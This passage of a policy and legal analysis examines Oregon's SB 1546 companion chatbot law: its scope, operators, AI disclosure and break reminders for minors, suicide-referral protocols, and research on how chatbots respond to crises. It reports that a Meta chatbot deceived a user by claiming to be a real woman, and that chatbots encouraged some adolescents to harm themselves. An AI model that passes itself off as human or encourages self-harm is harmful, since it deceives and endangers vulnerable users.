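These warnings give too little weight to the opening words of the definition. Baker Botts quotes the "designed to simulate" phrase but then says a system qualifies if it meets a "three-prong test" covering only memory, emotional questions and personal dialog. Troutman's analysis of a customer service bot also applies those three conditions without addressing whether anyone designed the bot to simulate a relationship. Under the full text, the human resources assistant would probably fall outside the law even if it met all three conditions. The features that worry MultiState satisfy one condition at most.

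*Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), calls the law's scope "more targeted" than California's and Washington's, partly because it has more exclusions. Miller Nash also uses the word "targeted". *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) names five states with broader language that covers any bot simulating human conversation, and Oregon is not one of them.

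FPF is right about the result, but its reasoning is less convincing. FPF's *The Rest of the West* describes Oregon's definition as "behavior-based", meaning that it depends on how a system operates in practice, and Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) likewise refers to "behavioral factors". The three means are behaviors, but the statute treats them as how a system carries out its design. FPF also warns that the law could apply to tools "not designed or marketed" as companions. It is right about marketing, since a company can't avoid the law by calling its artificial girlfriend a wellness tool, but its claim about design is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires design.

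The law firms have a stronger point about lawsuits. Troutman notes that a plaintiff may only need to get past a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case at the outset, to pressure a company to settle. Judges generally assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. What a company designed its chatbot to do is largely a factual question, and the best evidence is in the company's own files. A business whose help bot is friendly but doesn't remember users faces little risk, but one whose bot remembers users and asks about their feelings might spend a lot of money on a lawsuit even if it eventually wins.

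### Which companies count as operators

The law places its duties on operators. An operator is a person that "controls or makes" an AI companion or its platform "available to users in this state". A platform is a website, app or other combination of software and hardware that "allows or facilitates" both operating a companion and interacting with it. One companion can have several operators, and the law doesn't divide the duties among them.

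A companion chatbot can reach a teenager in Portland through several businesses. One company develops a language model, and another licenses it to build an app. The app hosts characters its users made, and the teenager downloads it from an app store.

The company that built the app is an operator because it runs the service and offers it to the public, even if it licenses the model from someone else. Eichen and Leong (2026) likewise conclude in *Chatbot laws* that all 12 state laws they discuss hold the organization that makes the bot available to users responsible, whichever model it uses. Baker Botts applies this to hospitals, universities and retailers that buy their chatbots from suppliers. That is correct, but the question of who operates a chatbot arises only if it is an AI companion.

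The model developer has a good argument that it is not an operator. It supplies its model to the app company, not to the teenager, and a model without memory or a persona isn't a companion. A plaintiff could answer that the developer "controls" the companion, since it can alter the model or cut off access. That argument would be stronger if the developer had helped design the character. A developer that also offers its own companion directly to the public is an operator of that product.

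The law covers a company whose app hosts companion characters, even if users wrote all of them, because the app lets people operate companions and interact with them, which makes it a platform. It is less clear whether the law covers a hobbyist who invents a character and shares it with strangers. The hobbyist is a "person" and has arguably made a companion available. But the surrounding provisions suggest that the legislature had businesses in mind. An operator must publish its protocol on "the operator's website" and count its crisis referrals each year, and a hobbyist who has only written a character's backstory has no way to count them.

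App stores raise a similar problem on a much larger scale. In everyday language, a store makes the app available to people in Oregon, and "facilitates" is loose enough to cover distribution. But a store doesn't see the conversations, so it could not detect a suicidal message or remind a child to take a break. Read in context, the definition probably doesn't cover app stores or the companies that rent out computing power, though the legislature didn't add an exclusion that would have removed the doubt.

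The phrase "users in this state" clearly covers someone who lives in Oregon and uses the app at home. Its ordinary meaning suggests physical location, so a Californian studying in Eugene would count while there. It is less clear whether a teenager from Portland still counts during a week in Idaho. The law doesn't require an operator to know where its users are. A company based elsewhere could block Oregon internet addresses, but the block would miss a user in Salem whose connection appears to come from Nevada, and that user is still in Oregon.

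The phrase also appears in only some provisions. The definition of an operator and the rule against offering a companion without a protocol include it, but the duties toward minors refer only to "a user". Read literally, those duties would require a company with users in Oregon to remind a child in Ohio to take a break. A court would probably read the Oregon limit into them, because otherwise Oregon's legislature would be setting the rules for children in the other 49 states.

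## When must users be told they are talking to AI?

SB 1546 requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would think the companion was human. But if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must tell that user in every case. Recent experiments suggest that a notice has a modest effect on people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human, and little or no effect on people who already know they aren't.

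### The notice for all users

Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's text, the general duty to disclose depends on what a reasonable person who "interacts with" the companion or its platform would believe, not on what a particular user believed. The operator's duty is therefore the same whether a user was unusually trusting or skeptical enough to recognize the chatbot as AI.

The notice must appear on the platform and be "clear and conspicuous". The law doesn't define those words or specify the notice's size, wording or frequency. A permanent label above the chat would almost certainly meet the standard, while a sentence buried in the terms of service would almost certainly not. A single message at sign-up is harder to judge, because a user may still be talking to the companion a year later. An on-screen label is also harder to judge during a voice call, when the user may not be looking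 at the screen.

Some apps make it hard to tell whether a person or an AI is writing. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues tested five popular companion apps in November 2025. One of them, Linky, lets users chat with other people as well as with AI characters. It sent the researchers large numbers of unsolicited messages without making clear which came from humans. A reasonable person could easily believe that a human wrote one of those messages. If Linky's characters meet the law's definition and the app works the same way in Oregon, its operator will owe users a notice. A general statement that some characters are artificial might not be enough, because users need to know which conversations are with AI.

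A chatbot can also create the duty by claiming to be human. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger that repeatedly assured a man named Thongbue Wongbandue that it was a real woman and gave him an address to visit. Meta declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people, according to RNZ (2025). If a companion chatbot made such claims to users in Oregon, its operator would struggle to argue that no reasonable person would believe them.

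The operator of an app sold openly as an artificial friend has a better argument that users would not reasonably mistake their companion for a person. *Beyond humanism* quotes Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", and Kindroid's "Your AI friend". Replika could also point out that its users design their companion's appearance.

A plaintiff could answer that the test concerns a person interacting with the companion, and that this person may never have read the advertising. The app itself may also present the companion as having a human life. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's character kept a "diary" of what it had supposedly done while the user was away, and that character profiles on another app, Paradot, listed a job and a home city. Even so, the operator would probably win if the user had built the companion from scratch. Its case would be weaker if users could reach a ready-made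 character through a link from a friend. Few operators should want to test the point, because a label costs almost nothing and each violation could cost $1,000.

### The stricter rule for minors

The reasonable-person test doesn't apply to the disclosure for minors, so Replika's slogan would be no defense if the operator had reason to believe a user was 15. The companion must also make this disclosure itself, whereas the general notice only has to appear somewhere on the platform.

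The law doesn't specify when the first disclosure is due. The obvious time is the start of the first conversation, since any delay would leave the minor uninformed in the meantime. It is less clear whether the companion must repeat the disclosure at the start of each new conversation.

After that, the companion must give a clear and conspicuous reminder "at a minimum of every three hours of interaction". The reminder must tell the user to take a break and repeat that the output is artificial. It doesn't have to lock the user out, so a teenager can dismiss it and keep chatting.

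The operator "shall cause" the companion to deliver the disclosure and the reminder, whereas most of the law's other duties toward minors, including the duty not to misrepresent what the companion is, require only "reasonable measures". If a software fault stops the reminders for a week, the operator has apparently broken the law, no matter how carefully it tested the system.

### How to count three hours

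The law doesn't say whether the three-hour count restarts when a user takes a break. Suppose a 15-year-old chats from 4:00 to 6:30, has dinner, and chats again from 7:15 to 9:00. If the operator adds the two sessions, the reminder is due at 7:45. If the count restarts after dinner, no reminder is due all evening, even though the user has spent more than four hours with the companion.

The wording of Oregon's law favors adding the sessions together. It refers only to three hours "of interaction". California's law refers to "continuing" interactions and Washington's to "continuous" interaction (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Oregon judges are not supposed to insert words that the legislature left out, such as "continuous".

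Operators have two reasonable replies. First, legislators changed the bill to align its notification rules with other states', which suggests they wanted something like California's rule. Second, someone who has just spent 45 minutes at dinner has already taken a break. Adding up time indefinitely would also produce odd results, because a teenager who chatted for 20 minutes a day would get a reminder every nine days.

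A court might therefore add up time within a day but let the clock restart after a long gap, such as a night's sleep. Gluck notes that it is unclear how long a pause resets the clock under California's rule, so copying that rule wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The Oregon law also leaves open whether "interaction" includes time when the app is open but nobody is typing. The safest approach is to count all the time a minor has the app open, without restarting the clock after short pauses. Operators that also serve Washington, which will require hourly AI notices for minors, may find it simpler to send Oregon's reminder hourly too.

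### What a label changes

Labeling a chat partner as AI can reduce closeness when people would otherwise believe they were talking to a human. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 students at German universities. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with a partner. The partner's answers were in fact written in advance, some by people and some by a language model.

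The second experiment compared 334 students who had all answered personal questions. The researchers told some that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of which was true. Students then rated how close they felt to the partner on a nine-step scale. The average was 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a small gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still grew by about 1.0 point during the conversation when students thought their partner was an AI, compared with 1.2 when they thought it was human.

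This is fairly good evidence for the general notice, which is meant for people who might mistake the chatbot for a human. It is weaker evidence about vulnerable users or long relationships, because the researchers excluded people with mental health problems and each student had only one short exchange.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found no detectable effect from a plain AI label. In the experiment, 2,610 adults discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", while a control group saw no banner.

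The banner didn't measurably change how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt or whether they would use it again. It also had no measurable effect on how right they thought they were (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (0.03). Stronger warnings that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't reliably weaken the effect of its advice.

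The two results are compatible because Kleinert and colleagues' label changed what people believed about their partner, whereas most people in the later experiment probably knew they were using a chatbot with or without a banner. A teenager who has chosen an AI companion probably knows this too. But the later experiment tested advice in a single conversation of eight exchanges and didn't measure attachment, so it can't show how a reminder would affect someone who has talked to the same companion for months.

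Other research shows that people become attached to chatbots they know are artificial. In an experiment lasting several weeks, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI adjusted to seek a relationship increased every measure of attachment, including how much people relied on it and how comfortable they felt confiding in it. Participants were asked about "the AI", so they presumably knew it was one. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, likewise found that people gave these conversations emotional significance despite knowing they were artificial.

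### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful. They published it as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on February 18, 2026, the day before the Oregon Senate first passed the bill. They start from the finding that users already know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

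They also argue that reminders could strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminding a user that the chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage them to confide more.

PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* offers some evidence against this step. It describes a small experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot presented as human, even though they knew it wasn't. Both findings could be true, since people might prefer to confide in a machine rather than a colleague and still open up more to a machine that seems human.

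The researchers' more serious concern is that telling isolated people their one source of support isn't human may distress them and make them feel more alone. In the most extreme cases, they warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and they cite a young person who died by suicide after writing about wanting to join the chatbot. That message doesn't show that a reminder played any part in the death.

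The concern about loneliness is more plausible. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found that some users who relied on a companion for emotional support became more aware that they lacked similar support from people. A reminder could sharpen that awareness, but the finding doesn't cover the effect of reminders.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abolish reminders. They think reminders may be less harmful in less emotional conversations, and they call for research on when to send them. They also want researchers to find the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026).

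### The case for reminders

Other researchers still recommend disclosure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "basic safeguard" and suggests that chatbots periodically break character to remind users that they are talking to AI. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of real conversations with chatbots, recommends pauses and reminders as guardrails. Neither paper reports a test of whether reminders work.

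Some indirect evidence supports them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But people who wanted social connection tended to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. If seeing a chatbot as humanlike drives those effects, interrupting that impression might reduce them.

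In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 of 45 people whose attachment scores had risen denied any emotional attachment, citing the AI's unnatural style and limited emotional intelligence. This fits the idea that noticing they are talking to a machine keeps people emotionally distant. However, a one-sentence reminder every three hours is a much weaker signal than a chatbot that constantly sounds artificial.

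*AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, makes the fullest policy argument. It accepts that legislators would be acting with "untested policy solutions" but argues that waiting also has drawbacks, as it did with social media. It recommends a permanent AI notice and a break reminder every two hours for users of all ages, which would go further than Oregon's law. It also proposes reviewing the data after a year, which Oregon's law does not provide for.

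As another reason for breaks, JCOTS cites research suggesting that long conversations make delusional thinking more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. A break could therefore help even a teenager who knows the companion is software, provided the teenager takes it. The experiments on labels don't show whether teenagers would, because neither tested a prompt to stop. Experience with social media gives some reason for doubt, since JCOTS reports that safety features platforms adopted voluntarily have repeatedly failed to work as intended.

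Operators can reduce the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. Oregon's law doesn't fix the reminder's exact words, so a companion could suggest calling a friend as well as taking a break. The law requires a reminder at least every three hours, so an operator can also send one early, during a calm part of the conversation. But the law has no exception for a user in distress, so the operator can't delay the reminder past three hours.

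## What must happen when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm?

To offer an AI companion in Oregon, an operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal and self-harm thoughts, referring the user to a crisis service, and intervening further if the thoughts continue. The duty covers users of every age. In recent tests, leading chatbots almost always referred users who stated such thoughts explicitly. They did much worse when the signs were indirect or the user turned the referral down. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's referral gets people to call a crisis service.

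### What the protocol must contain

Under SB 1546, an operator "may not allow users in this state access" to an AI companion or its platform without a protocol for responding to thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The operator therefore needs the protocol in place on January 1, 2027, even if no user in Oregon has mentioned suicide.

The protocol must use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent" in what the user writes or says. Ideation means thinking about suicide or self-harm, and intent means meaning to act. Self-harm counts even if the person doesn't want to die. The law doesn't explain how much evidence a method needs. A company would have a good argument that its method qualifies if it had checked the method against clinicians' judgments, but not if it used an untested list of keywords.

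The protocol must also prevent content that "encourages" suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. A survey can't show what the chatbots wrote, but the true rates would be alarming even if they were only a fraction of those figures.

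When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the companion must refer them to 988 and provide its contact information and a hyperlink. If the operator "identifies" the user as under 25, the companion may instead refer them to a youthline, a peer support service accredited by the American Association for Suicidology. An operator that doesn't know its users' ages has to use 988. The operator of a companion that talks aloud will need to show the hyperlink on a screen.

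If the user continues to express these thoughts after the referral, the companion must provide "additional intervention". The operator has to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that involves. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define the term, which leaves it unclear whether operators must do more than provide resources.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes recommended practices for clinicians. Clinicians assess how severe and imminent the risk is, connect people at high risk with emergency services, and encourage young people to involve a parent or another trusted adult. They may also help the person write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to turn to.

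A chatbot could help with a safety plan, but it would have trouble sending an ambulance without knowing the user's address. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, caution that practices designed for human counselors may not suit chatbots. Operators therefore have to follow best practices that nobody has yet settled for chatbots.

Finally, the operator must publish the details of its protocol on its website.

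### Does one missed message break the law?

Suppose an operator has a well-tested protocol, but its companion chatbot once fails to recognize a suicidal message from an Oregon user and gives no referral. The text of SB 1546 can be read either way on whether the operator has violated the law.

The operator would argue that it complied because this part of the law forbids allowing access without a protocol, and it had one. The referral appears in a list of what the protocol must "require", so a single failure to make the referral breaks the operator's own rules but not necessarily the statute. When legislators wanted to guarantee a result, they used stronger words, such as "shall cause" in the rule on break reminders for minors. Washington's law, which Gluck compares with Oregon's, requires operators to maintain and implement a protocol, while Oregon's only mentions having one.

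The user would argue that a protocol the companion doesn't follow is not "a protocol for using" detection methods. The law also requires operators to count the referrals they provided "under subsection (3)", which contains the protocol requirement. That wording suggests that the subsection requires operators to provide referrals as well as to write rules about them.

If an operator's system misses a single expression of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator has the better argument. No detector catches everything, and the law requires evidence-based methods, not perfect ones. Repeated misses of the same kind would be much harder to defend, because they would suggest that the methods don't work or that the operator isn't using them.

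An operator would be in a weaker position if its companion encouraged a user to attempt suicide. The law requires a protocol that "prevents" such content, and a plaintiff could argue that a protocol that let it through did not prevent it. Even one such reply might be enough to violate the law. Which reading a court adopts will also affect how many violations it counts, and so how much the operator owes.

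### How detection works

A common tool is a classifier, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. The language model talking to the user can also recognize signs of risk and respond to them.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. A classifier first flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, erring on the side of flagging too many. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages, and if it confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer those resources itself, whether or not the classifier flags the message.

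The researchers examined 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. In 80 of them, clinicians found signs of suicide or self-harm risk that the classifier system had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three concerned self-harm, and in one of them the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. Another user had invented a code of shapes and colors for different levels of risk, which the chatbot understood even though the classifier missed it.

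This is good evidence for using two layers of detection. It is weaker evidence that such systems miss almost no cases, because clinicians reviewed only conversations that another language model had already flagged. People who choose a mental health app may also speak more openly about suicide than people talking to a companion chatbot.

Warning signs are harder to detect when they are spread over several messages or days. Zuromski and colleagues report that adolescents often disclose suicidal thoughts gradually and in indirect language. A detector that checks each message separately can miss the pattern.

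OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one solution. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests on suicide and self-harm, these and related changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI reports only the improvement, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

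Oregon's law doesn't explicitly require operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm across conversations. But a system counts as an AI companion only if it retains information from earlier interactions, so an operator would struggle to explain why its companion couldn't connect messages a user sent on different days.

### Why most referrals could be mistaken

Even an accurate detector can send most of its referrals to people who aren't suicidal, because so few users are at risk at any given time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

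If the same share applies to a companion app with 1,000,000 users, 1,500 of them are at risk. This example also assumes that the app's detector catches 95% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not referred | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one referral in eight goes to someone at risk, and the detector still misses 75 people. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

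The share of correct referrals depends heavily on the assumptions. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of users who were not at risk, about 59% of referrals would be correct. A second check on flagged messages, like the one Ash uses, is meant to reduce wrong flags. If 1% of users were at risk, which is possible for an app that attracts lonely people, roughly half the referrals would be correct even with the original detector.

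A needless referral usually does little harm, since someone complaining about an exam only sees a phone number they don't need, but a missed referral could lead to a death. The law also sets no limit on needless referrals, so a cautious operator will make its detector flag too much. If the operator goes too far, users may see the number so often that they stop noticing it.

### How current chatbots respond

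Chatbots have become very reliable at responding when a user explicitly discloses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. However, a study published in August 2025 tested 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and found that mental health chatbots were falling short (Scienceline, 2026). Zuromski and colleagues report that most of the 29 provided emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

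*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. The chatbots referred the user to outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time, and nearly all of those referrals named a specific resource.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the simulated user declined it. The user turned down each referral, up to ten times, with scripted lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always stopping after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. The researchers also compared five chatbots with their previous versions, and the newer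 version stopped sooner in every case.

However, a chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping the user, a question that suicide prevention courses for the general public emphasize.

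These results bear on Oregon's duty to intervene further, but that duty applies to a user who "continues to express" suicidal or self-harm thoughts. A user who declines a referral and starts talking about medieval history, as the simulated users did, has arguably stopped expressing them. Because the House removed the rule on repeated referrals, the operator might owe that user nothing more.

Common Sense Media (2026) viewed Claude more favorably after testing the app in March, finding that it "holds firm even when users push back". Both results may be right, because Nepal and colleagues tested the underlying models without the instructions and banners a consumer app can add, and counted only recommendations to get outside help.

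Chatbots have more trouble with indirect signs than with explicit ones. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six major models it tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). One study that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed found that chatbots responded inappropriately to indirect messages at least 20% of the time.

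Recognizing a crisis doesn't guarantee a full response. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counselors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming the right crisis service.

Most of those incomplete responses still pointed the user toward some human help. Only 5.5% offered none at any point, which is about 2% of all conversations in which the model recognized the crisis. Overall, the median model met 71.4% of the clinicians' criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%.

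Almost all of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, which the law probably doesn't cover. Zuromski and colleagues found that companion apps tend to handle adolescents' crises less well than general-purpose chatbots and rarely offer crisis resources unless the user asks. They think this is because companies design the apps to keep people engaged. If they are right, the law's duty applies to the products where it is most needed.

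### What the companies say they do

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis helplines. In October 2025, the company reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard. It picked hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%.

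OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. The company may alert that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk.

The feature can only help users who have found it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it, and that ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested it belonged to another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, said the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

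Anthropic has published a protocol much like the one Oregon will require. The company says automated systems look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in its consumer app and display a banner with helplines, including 988 for users in the United States. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* adds that users may be offered a digital safety plan, which goes beyond providing a phone number.

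The protocol is only a few pages long and describes its methods in general terms. It says that outside experts, "evidence-based frameworks" and best practices inform the company's approach, but it doesn't name the frameworks or give error rates. It also doesn't give separate steps for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the banner. If companion operators publish documents like this one in 2027, readers will learn what each company intends to do but not how well its system works. It's debatable whether that satisfies the duty to publish "the details".

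### Does a referral prevent suicides?

The best recent evidence concerns the national launch of 988 in July 2022. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* compared suicides among people aged 15 to 34 with the number expected from earlier trends. There were 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

Holton cited the study in the May press release from Lines for Life, saying it "makes clear that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide". The release gives the period as 18 months, but it was two and a half years, as Lines for Life (2026) had stated in April.

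Holton's conclusion goes further than the study's. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (2026) notes that the researchers can't be certain 988 was the only cause of the decline. They also measured suicide deaths across the country after the launch, not outcomes for the people who called.

Suicides were 18.2% below the predicted number in the states where answered calls rose most, compared with 10.6% below in states where fewer people took up the service. This difference suggests that the calls helped. But the 10.6% gap suggests that something else was also reducing suicides, or that the predictions were too high.

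Even if calling 988 saves lives, a chatbot's referral helps only if the person acts on it. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis and been referred to a crisis line. None reported using one. The researchers found no study of whether young people follow such referrals. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line's number.

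Zuromski and colleagues suggest testing a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counselor instead of leaving the user to call. Oregon's law would allow this as a further intervention. They also recommend testing whether chatbots can help users overcome their reasons for not calling, since similar methods have shown promise outside chatbots.

The case for Oregon's referral rule is therefore reasonable but indirect. A link to 988 is easy to provide, and the service probably helps those who use it, but nobody yet knows how many people will follow the link.

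### Could a referral end a helpful conversation?

Some people confide in a chatbot because they feel they have nobody else, and a hotline number can feel like being turned away. Some of the adults in the interviews found the referral distressing. Zuromski and colleagues also cite a survey in which 3% of students who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide.

One of the three conversations in which Ash provided no crisis resources illustrates the objection. The user had felt an urge to self-harm and later commented that the urge went away after the conversation. Under Oregon's law, that conversation would count as a missed referral.

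The law doesn't require the companion to stop talking, because the Senate dropped the interruption rule. A referral can appear while the conversation continues. Ash, for example, shows a banner alongside the conversation when someone mentions a past suicide attempt but isn't in danger now. Most of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking after the user declined help.

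Letting the chatbot become the only source of help is also risky. The chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Zuromski and colleagues worry that young people who feel understood by a chatbot may put off telling a parent or a professional while their condition gets worse.

The objection is a good argument against clumsy referrals but not against Oregon's rule, which lets operators follow clinical advice after the first referral. That could mean asking what worries the user about calling instead of repeating the number.

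Using a banner carries a small legal risk. The protocol must require the "companion to provide" the referral, and a banner triggered by a separate classifier arguably comes from the platform rather than the companion. A court might well accept the banner, because the user receives the same information. An operator could avoid the question by having the companion mention the crisis line too.

### The annual report

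By December 31 of each year, every operator must post a public report that details its protocol and gives the number of times it provided a crisis referral in "the calendar year preceding the report". The report can't include information that identifies anyone.

That wording creates a problem for the first report, which is due by December 31, 2027. Read literally, it requires the report to cover 2026, when the law didn't yet apply. No operator could have made a referral under the law that year, so an operator could truthfully report zero.

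A court could instead read the phrase as the 12 months before the report, but "calendar year" normally means January to December. A cautious operator could post its protocol in 2027 with a count of any referrals it made in 2026, clearly labeled as voluntary. The first full year of figures under the law will cover 2027. Operators could publish them as early as January 2028 but may wait until the end of that year.

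A count of referrals doesn't show whether the right people received them or whether anyone called. The reports therefore won't let Oregon measure the safeguards' "real-world impact", despite what Lines for Life says in its May release. In the example of 1,000,000 users, the detector produced 11,410 referrals. A detector that missed all 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 9,985, almost as many. If it wrongly flagged 5%, it would produce nearly 50,000 and look far more active.

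The count also covers referrals rather than people. If a user refused help ten times, Gemini 3.7 Flash would typically have recommended it about 11 times and Claude Opus 5.5 once. If each recommendation included the required contact details, the same conversation could add about 11 to one operator's total and one to another's. The law doesn't specify whether a banner that stays on the screen counts once or every time it appears, or whether operators should exclude referrals to users in other states.

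The figures will still have some value. A large companion app that reports no referrals for a full year almost certainly has a detection problem. A sudden year-to-year fall would be worth investigating if the operator hadn't lost users or changed how it counts. The number of users who followed the link and the number who reached a counselor would be better evidence. The companies have the data on clicks, but the law doesn't require them to publish it.

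## What may a companion chatbot not say or do to a minor?

When an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, SB 1546 limits how its companion chatbot may flirt, plead, hand out rewards and describe itself. The operator must take reasonable measures to enforce those limits but doesn't have to succeed every time. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to check ages. Its limit on romance has a drafting flaw that lets an operator argue that a chatbot may court a 15-year-old if it discloses that it is AI.

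### When an operator has reason to believe a user is a minor

Miller Nash takes "minor" to mean anyone under 18. That is Oregon's general age of majority, so a court would almost certainly agree.

An operator knows a user is a minor if, for example, the user has given a date of birth that makes them 15. "Reason to believe" extends the duty to operators that lack such proof but have other evidence that the user is a minor. Gluck thinks the phrase probably requires companies to act on behavioral and contextual cues. Those could include messages about eighth-grade homework or a parent's complaint to customer support. A single mention of an algebra teacher is weak evidence, since adults take algebra too, but repeated references to middle school and a curfew would be hard to explain if the user were an adult.

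The law refers to "a user", so the evidence has to concern a particular person. Market research showing that a third of an app's users are teenagers wouldn't give its operator reason to believe that any particular user is a teenager.

A companion chatbot by definition retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the conversation, so an operator would have a weak argument that it can't be expected to know what is in chat logs no employee reads. If the chatbot asks a user how the ninth-grade dance went, the operator's system has already used information that indicates the user's age.

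Oregon's law does not require providers to check or estimate users' ages, and a court is unlikely to add that duty. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Georgia do require providers to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age, although Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features.

This gives operators some incentive not to investigate their users' ages, because running age-prediction software creates evidence they may have to disclose in a lawsuit. But ignoring evidence an operator already has won't help, because the test also covers facts that gave it reason to believe a user was a minor, even if it never drew that conclusion.

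### How services estimate age

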